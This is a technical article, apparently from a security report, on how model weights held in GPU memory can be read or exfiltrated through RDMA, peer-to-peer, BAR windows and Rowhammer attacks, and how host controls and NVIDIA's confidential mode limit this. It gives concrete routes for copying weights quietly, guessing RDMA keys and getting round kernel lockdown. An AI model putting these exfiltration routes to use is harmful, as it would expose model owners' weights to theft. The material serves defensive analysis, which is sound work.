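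Revocation in dma-buf works similarly. *RDMA* (Srouji, 2026) adds dma-buf export for the network card's own memory. In these patches, the exporter notifies every importer that the buffer is going away, waits for the hardware to finish its current operations, and then waits for the importers to remove their mappings. Srouji added both waits during review.

### Who may expose a buffer

NVIDIA's driver has used two methods to decide whether a program may pin GPU memory. The older one relies on two tokens that CUDA gives the program. Anyone who knows the tokens can map the GPU address space they identify, and the driver makes no further check. One token is a random 64-bit number, so guessing it isn't practical. NVIDIA deprecated the tokens in CUDA 6.0 but still supports them.

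If a driver supplies zeros in place of the tokens, NVIDIA's driver lets only the process that owns the memory pin it, so another program on the server can't expose the weights this way. An intruder who has taken over the program that serves the model can do so without root. They could also copy the weights with an ordinary CUDA call, so GPUDirect RDMA doesn't widen their access, but it lets them send the weights out of the server quickly and with little trace on its CPU.

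With dma-buf, a process that holds a buffer's file descriptor has permission to use the buffer. The memory's owner creates the descriptor, and Linux lets the owner pass it to another process, which can then register the buffer too. This is useful when one program manages memory and another handles the network. It also means that NVIDIA's driver doesn't have sole control over access.

A malicious kernel module can bypass all these checks because it runs in the same kernel as the driver that makes them. It could alter NVIDIA's driver, write BAR1's page tables itself, or tamper with the network card's translation tables. Any of these changes could let a card read pages that no program had offered. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Tsai and Zhang, 2019) describes the network card's translation tables as stored in system memory; the card holds copies of only the most used entries.

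NVIDIA's documentation doesn't describe the GPU checking which device sent a read. Software authorizes access beforehand. Once a page is mapped into BAR1 for the network card, another device that can send reads to the same address should be able to read it too.

### What a remote machine must hold

The network card makes its own checks on requests from outside. Xing, Hsu and colleagues, in *Bedrock*, describe three conditions that a request must meet:

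- It must name an existing queue pair, the two linked queues that form a connection between two cards.
- It must carry the correct remote key, or rkey, for a registered memory region.
- Its address must be inside that region.

If a request fails, the card drops it and doesn't tell the application. Each region also belongs to a protection domain, which is a group of connections with the same access rights. A key works only on connections in its domain. A region can be read-only or writable.

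InfiniBand adds partitions, which divide the machines on a network into groups. Every ordinary packet carries a 16-bit partition key, and cards and switches discard packets with the wrong one. Central management software assigns these keys, so a program can't choose its own partition.

NVIDIA's security guidelines for InfiniBand describe these keys as access tokens that are not used in any cryptographic operation. The guidelines also state that the card checks the rkey in hardware and that an attacker with root on the host cannot disable the check. The check protects against outsiders, but an attacker with root can still obtain a valid key by taking over the program that owns a buffer and having it register the memory.

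A remote machine can read only what a program has registered for remote reading, and that often doesn't include the weights. Serving software usually registers communication buffers, and may register the key-value cache when one server computes it and another uses it. Weights are more exposed in systems that send new versions straight from training GPUs to serving GPUs, because those systems register the memory that holds them. How much a stolen key reveals therefore depends on how the serving software divides its memory into registered regions. Tsai and Zhang found that most RDMA-based storage systems register a few large regions, so each key gives access to more memory.

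### How secret the keys are

Tsai and Zhang registered 5,000 memory regions on each of three generations of Mellanox cards (ConnectX-3, ConnectX-4 and ConnectX-5) and recorded the keys. The keys followed patterns that were easy to guess, and the first 500 increased in sequence. The local key, used on the same machine, always matched the remote key. They concluded that an attacker who guessed the key and the memory address could gain full access to a region, but they left building an attack for later work.

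In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) built several attacks, injecting packets into other users' connections and gaining unauthorized access to memory. Taranov and Rothenberger published their code with a list of ten weaknesses, including poor randomness in the keys, a single key generator for all users, and memory regions at consecutive addresses.

Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker can work out or guess the values needed. Queue pair numbers go up by one, so a user whose own number is *n* knows that the lower numbers are valid. On Broadcom's cards, each new key is the previous one plus a fixed amount. To inject a packet into someone else's connection, an attacker must also match the connection's 24-bit sequence number. Trying all 16.8 million values took 10 seconds on Mellanox cards and 23 seconds on Broadcom's.

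Better random numbers would give only limited protection, because the keys are short. In the kernel mailing-list discussion *RDMA/mana_ib* (2022), Linux developers note that a key has 32 bits, 8 of which are reserved for a rotating part. A modern encryption key has 128 or more. Trying all 2³² values at the speed of the Mellanox test would take about 43 minutes. A real attacker would probably need longer, since errors can shut down a connection and each guess also needs a valid address.

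Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues point out that RDMA puts the access tokens in every message, so an attacker who can watch the network can read them instead of guessing. They proposed sRDMA, a protocol in which the network cards authenticate and encrypt the messages. Commercial cards have since gained encryption too. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the example of PSP, a Google protocol that runs in the card's hardware. This encryption protects data between two network cards, but the data is still in plaintext on the PCIe bus and in GPU memory, so it doesn't keep the weights from the host.

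Connection setup has also had flaws. *NeVerMore* (2022) found that the Linux module that manages RDMA connections generated its secret connection numbers badly, so an unprivileged user could work out the numbers of other users on the same machine and forge a request to disconnect them.

These studies mostly concern RDMA to system memory. Their results should also apply to GPU memory, because the card checks the same keys whichever memory a region is in, and Tsai and Zhang name GPUDirect among the technologies at risk. It is less clear how far the results apply to current hardware, because ConnectX-5 is three generations older than the ConnectX-8 in Blackwell servers, and newer cards may generate keys differently. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) still calls the keys and sequence numbers insufficient, but relies on earlier work for this. In NVIDIA's example test, the two servers printed keys that differ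 by only 3, which would fit a predictable generator, though a single pair of keys is weak evidence.

RDMA reads are hard to detect, even when the keys are secure, because they don't run any code on the server's CPU and so don't appear in its usual logs. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that a leaked key therefore allows fast, undetected copying of data. Xing and colleagues propose logging RDMA requests in the network switches, which handle every packet. Tsai and Zhang suggest monitoring at the sender or in programmable network cards. InfiniBand's management software also collects traffic counters from cards and switches, so it would register the volume of a large transfer but not its contents.

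### How one GPU reads another over PCIe

Two GPUs in one server can use the same mechanism without a network card. When an entry in the first GPU's page tables is marked as system memory, the GPU sends a PCIe request to the address in the entry. If that address is inside a second GPU's BAR1, the request goes to the second GPU, which returns the data. The program on the first GPU just reads from what looks like its own address space.

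The two H100s in the running example can exchange their partial results by peer-to-peer transfer, or one can write to a shared buffer in system memory for the other to read. For an ordinary CUDA program, NVIDIA's driver writes the page table entries and gives the program access only to memory that the program owns or that another process has shared with it. But whoever controls the driver can point an entry at any page in the second GPU's BAR1.

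An attacker who corrupted a GPU's page tables from an unprivileged program, as in *GPUBreach*, could in principle point an entry at a second GPU's memory. The access would succeed only if the second GPU's BAR1 exposes those pages and nothing on the route blocks the request.

### The 2024 tinygrad change

NVIDIA doesn't officially enable peer-to-peer transfers on some GeForce consumer cards, such as the RTX 4090, according to *Why bother with NCCL P2P?* (2025). On these cards, NCCL uses slower routes, or software may fail with errors that are hard to interpret.

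In April 2024, the developers of tinygrad, an open-source machine-learning framework, published a modified version of NVIDIA's open-source driver that enabled these transfers on the RTX 4090, a consumer card. NVIDIA's older method used mailbox hardware in the GPU, designed when BAR1 was small, and the RTX 4090 lacks working mailboxes. But its BAR1 is large enough to cover its 24 GB of memory, and NVIDIA's driver already contained a method for Hopper GPUs that goes through BAR1. The tinygrad developers made the driver use that method on the RTX 4090. The modified driver writes the second GPU's bus addresses into the first GPU's page tables and marks the entries as system memory.

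The change showed that the card's hardware could already answer a peer's reads and that the feature was missing because of the driver software. *patching nvidias driver and vllm to enable p2p on consumer gpus* (2026) describes a later community version of the driver and gives one user's view that NVIDIA restricted the feature for commercial reasons, to steer buyers towards professional cards. Whatever NVIDIA's motive, a restriction in a driver doesn't stop anyone who can replace the driver, as root normally can.

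The modification also maps all of the card's memory into BAR1 at once, whereas GPUDirect RDMA maps only the buffers that programs pin. Any device that can reach BAR1 can then read everything on the card, including the weights.

The performance gain from direct transfers can be small. In *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a user split a model across two RTX 5090s and served it with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. Direct transfers raised performance by 2.7% on average over the route through system memory. The user ran each test once, so some of the gain may be noise. Direct transfers also add little privacy from the host, which can read data passing through system memory but can still read both cards' BAR1 when the cards exchange data directly.

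### The route through the bus

PCIe has the shape of a tree. At its root is the root complex, the part of the CPU that connects the bus to the processor and system memory. Switches lower down let several devices share a link. NVIDIA distinguishes three routes between a GPU and another device:

| Route | Performance |
|---|---|
| Through PCIe switches only | Best |
| Through one CPU | Works, but more slowly; reads can be very slow on some processors |
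| From one CPU to another | Possibly very slow or unreliable |

The fastest route goes through a PCIe switch. The CPU has the least control over this route because the switch can pass requests between devices without involving the IOMMU. On the other routes, requests go through the CPU chip, but no software on the CPU handles them.

NVIDIA requires the two devices to share a root complex and says GPUDirect RDMA works only if the IOMMU is off or leaves addresses unchanged. A server set up this way therefore gives up some of the protection an IOMMU could provide.

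### NVLink

With NVLink, one GPU's page tables can also point to another GPU's memory, but requests travel over a separate link or through dedicated NVLink switches. They don't use BAR1 or pass through the root complex, the PCIe switches or the IOMMU. NVIDIA lists the H100's total NVLink bandwidth as 900 GB/s, or 450 GB/s in each direction, which is about seven times the limit of its PCIe link. At 450 GB/s, one GPU could copy another's 80 GiB of memory in about 0.2 seconds.

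An ordinary network card has no NVLink connection, so it can't read GPU memory that way. Fewer devices can therefore read GPU memory over NVLink than over PCIe, where any device in a slot can send requests. But the host's PCIe controls don't affect NVLink traffic, so the separation between two GPUs on NVLink depends on their page tables and how the NVLink switches are configured.

### Storage and CPU mappings

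NVIDIA describes GPUDirect Storage as a direct path between GPU memory and storage, which can be a drive in the server or a file system on the network. Programs usually use it to load data, such as model weights, into GPU memory without first copying it to system memory. They can also use it to write weights from GPU memory to a file. It requires its own kernel module, `nvidia-fs`, and current versions also require NVIDIA's open driver.

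CPU mappings can use the same pinning interface. For example, GDRCopy's kernel module pins a program's GPU memory the way a network driver would, then maps it for the CPU. The same limits apply to what a program can map.

In the table, "set-up only" means that software on the CPU arranges the access but doesn't take part in the transfers that follow.

| Path | Initiator | Privilege needed | Does the CPU see the traffic? |
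|---|---|---|---|
| GPUDirect RDMA to a registered buffer | Remote machine, through the network card | To expose the buffer: ownership of the memory, after root has set up the drivers. To read it: a connection, the rkey and the address | Set-up only |
| GPUDirect RDMA to memory that no program offered | Network card under the control of malicious kernel code | Kernel rights on the system that runs the GPU's driver | Set-up only, and the malicious code can hide it |
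| Network transfer started by the GPU | Program running on the GPU | An ordinary CUDA program with access to the card's queues and doorbell | Set-up only |
| Direct read of BAR1 | Device with malicious firmware | No account on the server; a route to the address, and pages already in BAR1 | No |
| Peer-to-peer over PCIe | Second GPU | An ordinary CUDA program for memory it owns or shares; control of the driver for anything else | Set-up only |
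| Peer-to-peer over NVLink | Second GPU | The same as over PCIe | Set-up only |
| GPUDirect Storage | Program on the CPU; the storage device or network card moves the data | Ownership of the GPU memory and access to the file, after root has loaded the module | The requests, but not the data |
| CPU mapping of BAR1 | Program on the CPU | Ownership of the memory, after root has loaded the module; kernel rights for anything else | Yes, the CPU does the reading |

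## What ordinary host controls stop

Servers had controls on devices and drivers long before confidential computing. Most of them work well against a faulty network card or a rival tenant, but they do little against the host itself because the host's software configures nearly all of them.

### The IOMMU

The IOMMU checks neither CPU loads through the BARs nor transfers over NVLink. It mainly protects system memory from devices.

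The IOMMU can block a network card from reading BAR1 only if the request passes through it. The read then fails if the IOMMU's tables for the card have no entry for the GPU's window. If the kernel has added an entry because a program registered a GPU buffer, the read succeeds, and the IOMMU can't check whether the program's owner wanted it.

An IOMMU can be enabled and still restrict very little. Linux has a setting that lets the host's own devices use physical addresses directly, while devices assigned to virtual machines stay confined. Administrators choose it for speed, and it satisfies NVIDIA's condition for GPUDirect RDMA. But it also lets a network card operated by the host reach all of system memory and any GPU window the hardware will route its requests to. OSG (2026), a US consortium that pools computers for research, tells its members to check that the IOMMU is both enabled and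 "actively enforcing DMA isolation".

Some devices can also ask the IOMMU for a translation in advance, store it, and mark later requests as already translated. The IOMMU normally accepts that mark, so a card with malicious firmware could put it on any address. Linux turns this feature off for devices on external ports such as Thunderbolt, but usually not for cards in ordinary internal slots.

### Access Control Services

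Access Control Services (ACS), a set of optional PCIe controls in switches, root ports and some devices, determines whether a request between two devices reaches the IOMMU. In the running example, one of the two H100s might share a switch with a network card that sends a read to an address in the GPU's BAR1. Without ACS, the switch uses the address to route the read straight to the GPU. If ACS request redirection is enabled, the switch sends the read up to the root complex, where the IOMMU can check it before it comes back down to the GPU.

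ACS can also check that a device isn't using another device's identity. The IOMMU uses the identity in a request to choose which tables apply, so a device that used another's identity would get that device's permissions.

Redirection slows down the transfers that GPUDirect RDMA is meant to speed up. Traffic that could stay within the switch instead crosses the link to the CPU twice and competes with other traffic there. Operators of large GPU clusters therefore often turn redirection off on servers without virtual machines. Linux has a boot option for this, and when it is used, the kernel puts the affected devices in one IOMMU group.

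A compromise is to let requests marked as already translated go directly between devices and send all others upstream for checking. This restores most of the speed, but it is secure only if devices don't falsely mark their requests. An unofficial kernel patch, popular with hobbyists, makes Linux treat devices as separate even when the hardware doesn't separate them. This makes passthrough possible on cheap motherboards but adds no isolation.

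ACS and the IOMMU defend GPU memory against a malicious network card when ACS redirection is on and the IOMMU tables are strict, though the card could still read GPU pages that a program had registered for it. However, kernel code on the host can change both the ACS settings and the IOMMU tables while the server is running.

### Secure boot, module signing and kernel lockdown

Three Linux protections are meant to keep the root user from running code in the kernel. With secure boot, the server's firmware starts a boot loader only if it has a trusted signature, and the boot loader checks the kernel the same way. With module signing enforced, the kernel loads only modules signed with a trusted key. Kernel lockdown, part of Linux since 2019, blocks other ways root could change the running kernel. Its stricter level also stops root from reading kernel memory. Several Linux distributions turn lockdown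 on automatically when the server starts with secure boot.

Lockdown stops a root program from mapping a device's BAR through the kernel's usual files, so root can't reach PRAMIN that way. It also stops root from changing ACS settings by writing to a device's configuration registers. Module signing blocks the other obvious approach, loading a custom kernel module that reads GPU memory. For *GDDRHammer*, a study of memory faults in GPUs, Hu, Brown and colleagues extended a research module called nvdebug to find and read the GPU's page tables. They used it only to learn how NVIDIA's driver arranges memory, but it shows that kernel code faces few obstacles to reading a GPU's memory.

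Several gaps remain even when all three protections are on:

- Root can take over the program that serves the model, for example with a debugger, and have it copy its own weights through an ordinary CUDA call. Lockdown doesn't forbid this because the kernel stays unchanged.
- Administrators often build NVIDIA's driver on the server and sign it there. If the signing key stays on the server, root can use it to sign a modified driver.
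- VFIO still works, since passthrough needs it, and its purpose is to give a program access to a device's windows. Moving a GPU to VFIO means taking it away from the driver that runs the model, so the model would stop, and a reset would normally follow.
- A signature shows who approved a driver, not whether the driver is free of bugs.

These protections also assume that the attacker doesn't control the firmware settings or the kernel. A server's operator can start a different kernel by turning off secure boot or adding their own key. Restarting clears the model from the GPU, but the owner's software will load it again. A hypervisor operator doesn't need to restart the guest, because the hypervisor runs beneath the guest's kernel and can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory regardless of the restrictions that kernel enforces.

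The owner of the weights, connecting remotely, would find it hard to notice any of this. A modified host kernel can falsely report that lockdown is on, and only attestation could reveal that.

### What passthrough isolates

GPU passthrough gives good protection between tenants. The CPU translates a virtual machine's addresses through an additional set of page tables, which the hypervisor writes. If a tenant's tables have no entry for the GPU's windows, the tenant has no address that reaches them. The IOMMU similarly limits the GPU's DMA to the memory of the virtual machine that the GPU is assigned to. Even a tenant who takes full control of the GPU's driver controls only a guest and does not gain control of the host.

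The hypervisor writes both sets of tables, so it can give itself access to the windows without telling the guest. When QEMU maps BAR1 into the guest, it already has the window in its own address space. In an ordinary virtual machine, the host can also read the guest's system memory. The weights usually pass through that memory on their way from disk to GPU, so the host may not need to access the GPU to read them.

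Tenants also use the same card one after another. Lin and colleagues cite earlier attacks that recovered web pages and AI model outputs from data left in GPU memory. On their own test card, NVIDIA's software overwrote freed memory with zeros. A cloud provider has to make sure this happens between customers, including after a crash.

### Page tables under attack

When tenants share a GPU, its page tables keep their memory separate, as passthrough does when each tenant has a whole card. GPUBreach broke this isolation using Rowhammer, and two other research teams did the same in 2026.

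*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) flipped up to eight bits across four memory banks of an RTX A6000 and used the flips to reduce the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%. The attacker could not read any data, so these first results looked less serious than the 2026 attacks, which targeted the GPU's page tables.

For GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found 34 bit flips in six memory banks of an RTX A6000, nine of them usable. Preparation took about three hours per usable flip, after which they could take over the card's memory in less than 20 seconds. They also recovered a private cryptographic key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although the key was in GPU memory for less than a millisecond per attempt. Model weights are a far easier target because they stay in GPU memory for as long as the model runs.

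Hu and colleagues tested more cards than anyone else. Of 17 RTX A6000s, 16 had bit flips, averaging 1,032 per gigabyte and ranging from 233 to 4,051. Eight cards of the next generation, the RTX 6000 Ada, had none. With 16 vulnerable cards, the earlier findings are unlikely to have come from one bad card, although all 25 cards tested used Samsung memory. On an A6000, the full attack took an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials to reach all GPU and CPU memory, not counting the initial search for bit flips.

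In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues showed that the problem also affects the RTX 3060, a common desktop card, where they found over 1,100 bit flips. They corrupted a page directory, one level above the page tables that the other two teams attacked, and also gained root on the host.

Counts from different test set-ups are hard to compare, so the table uses the per-gigabyte rates *GPUThor* gives for the one card all four studies tested. *GPUThor*'s own rate comes from tests with ECC off.

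| Study | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Access gained | ECC during the attack | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, GeForge | 18 | All GPU memory, host memory, root | Off | Off |
| Lin and colleagues, GPUBreach | 45 | All GPU memory, root | Off | On |
| Hu and colleagues, GDDRHammer | 758 | All GPU and CPU memory | Off | Off, according to *GPUThor* |
| *GPUThor* | 114,488 | Root | On | On |

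### The IOMMU in the Rowhammer attacks

GPUBreach works with the IOMMU enabled, unlike GeForge and GDDRHammer, according to the account in Schneier (2026), *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* describes GeForge as working "even when IOMMU is disabled", which wrongly implies that disabling the IOMMU makes the attack harder. Wan and colleagues list access to host memory as possible without an IOMMU. Hu and colleagues don't give the IOMMU setting in their paper, so the table's entry for GDDRHammer is based on *GPUThor*.

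With the IOMMU off, an attacker who controls a GPU's page tables can use the GPU to reach any address in system memory. With it on, the GPU in Lin and colleagues' tests could reach only the buffers it shares with NVIDIA's driver. They still obtained root, because the driver used values from those buffers without checking them in dozens of places, and false values made it corrupt kernel memory. They assumed that an attacker could learn certain kernel addresses by other known methods. This part of the attack worked on driver versions 545 to 580.

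Module signing is meant to allow drivers like the one in those tests. An earlier attack called Thunderclap also used shared buffers to get past an IOMMU, but it used a purpose-built malicious device, while GPUBreach needed only a program running on a normal GPU.

None of this stops an attacker from stealing weights from the same card. The attacker can read all of the card's memory without sending any requests to the host, so the IOMMU is not involved.

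OSG reports that, in NVIDIA's August 2026 guidance, proper IOMMU isolation can block or substantially limit the route to the host. The published evidence supports "limit" better than "block". To block GPUBreach's route, the driver would also have to check what it reads from the GPU, as Lin and colleagues recommend. They also suggest keeping page tables physically apart from user data, which would protect other tenants' memory too.

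### Error correction and data-centre GPUs

ECC stopped the first three attacks in the table. On these workstation cards, it can repair one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detect two, and those attacks had flipped only one bit per block. NVIDIA therefore recommended turning it on. *GPUThor* produced far more flips, between about 73,000 and 378,000 per gigabyte on four card models with ECC off. These included 387 double flips, which ECC can detect but not repair, and two triple flips, which it can miss.

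With ECC on, an A6000 under attack had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error left the card unusable until it was reset, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. A crash doesn't expose weights, but *GPUThor* also achieved privilege escalation despite ECC. Even a detected error could help the attacker, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds before it stopped. NVIDIA now advises using both ECC and IOMMU isolation, and warns that a driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem.

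So far, HBM has protected the H100s in the running example from these attacks. *GPU Memory Exploits*, the joint project page of the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, answers "Currently, no" to whether the A100 and H100 are affected, and explains that error correction inside the memory chips probably hides single flips. The GPUHammer researchers also saw no flips on an A100.

That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove safety. Hu and colleagues cite a laboratory study that found Rowhammer in HBM2 chips, and NVIDIA's notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that may be affected. Such attacks can also improve quickly, as they did on one model of card, where the count rose from 45 flips per gigabyte to over 114,000. An owner of weights on H100s has little reason to fear this attack today, but should be cautious about assuming that the GPU's page tables will always keep strangers out of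 each other's memory.

Some data-centre GPUs don't use HBM. NVIDIA's A10, which many clouds rent out for running models, has GDDR6, the type of memory in the successful attacks. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed that the A10 is vulnerable. Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on the L4, another server card, but the part of their attack that targets the host worked when they simulated a flip.

GPUBreach relies on a feature that gives the CPU and GPU a common address space, and some virtual-GPU configurations for shared cards turn that feature off. Lin and colleagues list the attack's effect as unknown on GPUs that NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature has divided into hardware partitions, and on GPUs in confidential mode.

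### Controls and adversaries

In the table, "yes" means that a control, when set up correctly, stops the adversary from reading weights in GPU memory. The table leaves out confidential mode, the only control designed to protect against the host itself.

| Adversary | IOMMU with ACS | Secure boot, module signing and lockdown | Passthrough of a whole GPU | GPU page tables with ECC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
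| Root user on the host | No | Partly: they block unsigned modules and direct BAR access, but root can take over the serving program | No | No |
| Hypervisor operator | No | No | No | No |
| Malicious driver | No | Partly: they keep out unsigned drivers but don't restrain a driver once it is loaded | Partly: a driver in one guest can't reach another guest's GPU | No |
| Peer device | Yes, except for pages mapped for that device | No | Only through the IOMMU and ACS | No |
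| Another tenant | No, on a shared GPU | No | Yes, if the provider clears the memory between tenants | Usually; Rowhammer has defeated them on some GDDR6 cards |
| Person with physical access | Partly: they restrict an added device but not a probe on the bus | Partly: they hinder starting other software if the firmware settings are locked | No | No |

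## How confidential mode closes the windows

In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the GPU itself checks access to its memory. Firmware signed by NVIDIA, rather than the host's software, configures this check each time the chip starts. The host can still send reads to the GPU over PCIe, but they should no longer return the contents of protected memory.

Confidential mode works only with a confidential VM, which protects the weights before they reach the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) dates the mode's early-access release on Hopper to July 2023 and its general release to February 2024. Blackwell GPUs also support it.

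### The protected region

Confidential mode divides GPU memory into two parts. The host and other devices cannot access the protected part, which NVIDIA calls the compute protected region (CPR). NVIDIA does not restrict outside access to the rest, so the mode protects weights only if they are in the CPR.

The amount of unprotected memory depends on the set-up. According to a comment in NVIDIA's open driver, a GPU has no unprotected memory when it is the only one in a virtual machine. The comment is from an early revision of the file, with a copyright notice that ends in 2023. Code in the same file copies data through shared memory without encrypting it, so the file predates the finished feature and the rule may have changed since. If the rule still holds, the host can't read any of the card's memory in the most common set-up. The standard form of the mode allows only one GPU per confidential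 VM, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). Protected PCIe, a separate mode for eight Hopper GPUs in one confidential VM, has different rules.

Data in the protected region is stored in plaintext. The GPU computes on it at full speed because nothing has to decrypt it first, and the data's safety depends on the GPU blocking outside access. NVIDIA considers this acceptable on the H100 because the HBM chips are in the same package as the processor, where everyday physical attack tools can't reach them. On the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose memory chips are outside the package, the GPU encrypts traffic to and from them.

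### From film playback to the H100

The design began with copy protection for films. A GPU that plays a protected film has to decrypt and decode each frame, and anyone who could read the decoded frames from GPU memory could copy the film. NVIDIA therefore added a video protected region to hold these frames. A secured display engine may read from the region and send the picture to the screen. If any other engine reads from the region and then tries to write outside it, the hardware raises a fault and stops the write.

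When confidential computing appeared, NVIDIA's engineers asked whether the same approach could protect computation. They built a prototype, Ampere Protected Memory, on Ampere GPUs. New firmware created a protected area for computing. SEC2, a small security processor inside the GPU, was the only engine that could read from this area and write outside it, and it encrypted whatever it wrote.

The prototype kept data confidential, but not program code. It couldn't stop an attacker from altering either one, for example to make the GPU produce wrong answers. NVIDIA gave it a separate name so that customers wouldn't mistake it for full confidential computing, and Microsoft offered it in a private preview on Azure.

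Full protection needed new hardware, which NVIDIA's confidential-computing team requested late in the H100's development, but some of the groundwork already existed. NVIDIA had authenticated GPU firmware since the V100, and its next two generations added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. Hopper added a root of trust on the chip, the fixed starting point for checking everything that loads afterwards. These checks matter because the firmware sets up the firewalls, and a host that could load its own firmware could leave them open.

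### What engines inside the GPU may write

Blocking reads from outside isn't enough, because a GPU can also send data out itself. If a page table entry points to system memory that the host can read, a program on the GPU could copy the weights there in plaintext.

Confidential mode prevents this by extending the rule from film playback. An engine that works with protected memory can't write outside it unless its hardware encrypts the data. The compute engines, which run CUDA programs, have no such encryption hardware. According to Gu and colleagues, once a compute engine accesses the protected region, any attempt to read or write other memory causes a fault. Blocking reads stops the host from feeding false data directly to a running program.

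Copy engines do have encryption hardware, and they are the only engines open to ordinary programs that may cross the boundary. What they do depends on where the data starts and ends:

| From | To | What the copy engine does |
|---|---|---|
| Protected region | Protected region | Can copy plaintext |
| Protected region | Unprotected memory | Encrypts the data |
| Unprotected memory | Protected region | Decrypts the data and checks that nobody has changed it |
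| Unprotected memory | Unprotected memory | Can copy the data as it is |

"Unprotected memory" here includes the system memory that the GPU shares with the confidential VM. The GSP, the processor that manages the GPU, can also encrypt outgoing data. SEC2's role has changed since Ampere. On the H100, it can decrypt and verify data but can't encrypt it, so other engines now send protected data out.

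The rule for compute engines may also limit attacks such as GPUBreach, which reached the host through the driver's buffers in system memory. A compute engine confined to the protected region couldn't write to those buffers. This is an inference from the rule, and Lin and colleagues list the attack's effect in confidential mode as unknown.

### The firewalls and the BAR0 decoupler

Confidential mode has three barriers against access from outside:

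- The PCIe firewall blocks access from the bus to the protected region.
- The BAR0 decoupler, part of the PCIe firewall, hides most of the GPU's control registers.
- The NVLink firewall blocks other GPUs from reading the protected region over NVLink.

The PCIe firewall protects the memory itself, so it should work whether a read comes through BAR1, BAR2 or PRAMIN.

The decoupler is needed because reading memory is only one way to attack a GPU. Changing certain settings in BAR0 might weaken another protection or alter a program's results. NVIDIA aimed to protect every register that could compromise the guest's data or computations. The host keeps access to a limited set of registers because it still has to manage the card.

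The NVLink firewall is separate because NVLink traffic bypasses the PCIe interface.

The PCIe firewall also applies to the guest, so even the trusted driver in the confidential VM can't read the protected region through BAR2. The driver has to request that the GSP move the data in encrypted form. An exception for the guest would be unsafe because the GPU would have to reply in plaintext over a bus that the host can watch, and the host could try to pass off its own requests as the guest's.

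Other functions had to move for the same reason. On an ordinary GPU, the driver can read the log of memory faults directly. In confidential mode, the log is in the protected region, so the GSP encrypts each entry and copies it out for the driver.

### The scan of an H100's BAR0

Gu and colleagues tested the decoupler by acting as a hostile host. Their program read all of an H100's BAR0, 4 bytes at a time, first with confidential mode off and then with it on. BAR0 is 16 MiB on this card, so each pass took 4,194,304 reads. They sorted the results into non-zero values, zeros and error codes, which have a recognisable pattern.

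| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% (about 333,000) | 0.02% (1,042) |
| Zero | 11.81% (about 495,000) | 99.78% (about 4.19 million) |
| Error code | 80.25% (about 3.37 million) | 0.19% (about 8,000) |

With confidential mode off, the share of zeros is 100% minus the shares of the other two results. The counts marked "about" are calculated from the percentages.

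With confidential mode on, the number of positions that returned a value fell by a factor of about 320. Of the 333,000 positions that returned a value with the mode off, at most 1,042 still did, so the decoupler hid about 99.7% of what the host could previously read. Gu and colleagues report in their conference slides that it hid 99.78% of control registers, but that figure is misleading because more than 90% of positions returned an error or zero even with the mode off and so had nothing visible to hide.

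The remaining 1,042 positions hold just over 4 KB. The host can't read 70 GB of weights through 4 KB of registers unless the registers' contents change as it reads, as PRAMIN's do when the driver moves the window. PRAMIN is 1 MiB, or about 262,000 of the positions in the scan, so nearly all of it must have returned zeros or errors. But the scan didn't move the window, and the memory behind it could have been empty.

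Even a small number of visible registers could be a risk if one of them has an important function, such as positioning PRAMIN. NVIDIA doesn't publish the meaning of most registers, and Gu and colleagues found only a few of the visible ones named in its open driver and management tools. One known example is a pointer that moves when the GPU logs a memory fault. Gu and colleagues call on NVIDIA to explain what the visible registers do and why the host needs them.

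Several other questions remain open:

- The program only read registers. A register that returns zero might still accept a write, and writes are what change the GPU's behaviour.
- A zero doesn't reveal its cause. The register may be hidden, there may be no register at that address, or its true value may be zero.
- The test card ran an older version of the GPU's start-up firmware than the minimum that NVIDIA listed for the H100 in August 2025. The set of visible registers may have changed.
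- The results cover only the H100. On the B200, BAR0 is four times as large, so a similar scan would need about 16.8 million reads.

The scan is good evidence that the decoupler works broadly as NVIDIA describes, since a design fault would probably have left far more registers visible. But it can't rule out that one of the registers still visible is dangerous.

### What is known about BAR1

Someone copying weights from an ordinary GPU would most likely use BAR1. NVIDIA says the firewall blocks all CPU access to the protected region, which implies that BAR1 is closed too. Gu and colleagues describe the firewall the same way, but their scan covered only BAR0.

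NVIDIA's open driver gives some indirect evidence. Its older code has a general check for whether the GPU is blocking access through its BARs, and if so, the start-up code doesn't set up BAR2. The functions that size BAR1, divide it among programs and connect its page tables contain no such check, so the driver seems to prepare BAR1 as usual.

That doesn't mean the window gives access to protected memory. When the driver needs to read or write GPU memory, it makes the same general check and, if the GPU is blocking access, sends the transfer through the GSP. On an ordinary GPU, the CPU would copy the data through BAR1 or BAR2. The driver therefore treats both windows as unusable for this copying, even though it skips the set-up only for BAR2.

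According to NVIDIA's operations guide (2025), confidential mode also doesn't support GPUDirect RDMA, which relies on BAR1. This is what one would expect if the firewall closes BAR1.

The driver's code shows what NVIDIA expects the GPU to allow, but reading it doesn't test the hardware. The driver runs inside the confidential VM, so an attacker on the host would use different software, and only the GPU could block that software's access.

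The table compares NVIDIA's statements with the outside evidence for each path to the protected region.

| Path | NVIDIA's statement | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Control registers in BAR0 | The decoupler hides most of them | Gu and colleagues confirmed this for reads on an H100 |
| PRAMIN, in BAR0 | The PCIe firewall blocks all protected memory | The same scan found almost no data, but only with the window in one position |
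| BAR1 | The PCIe firewall blocks all protected memory | The scan didn't cover it; the driver's code and the lack of GPUDirect RDMA fit the statement |
| BAR2 | The PCIe firewall blocks all protected memory | Gu and colleagues recorded the driver using the GSP instead |
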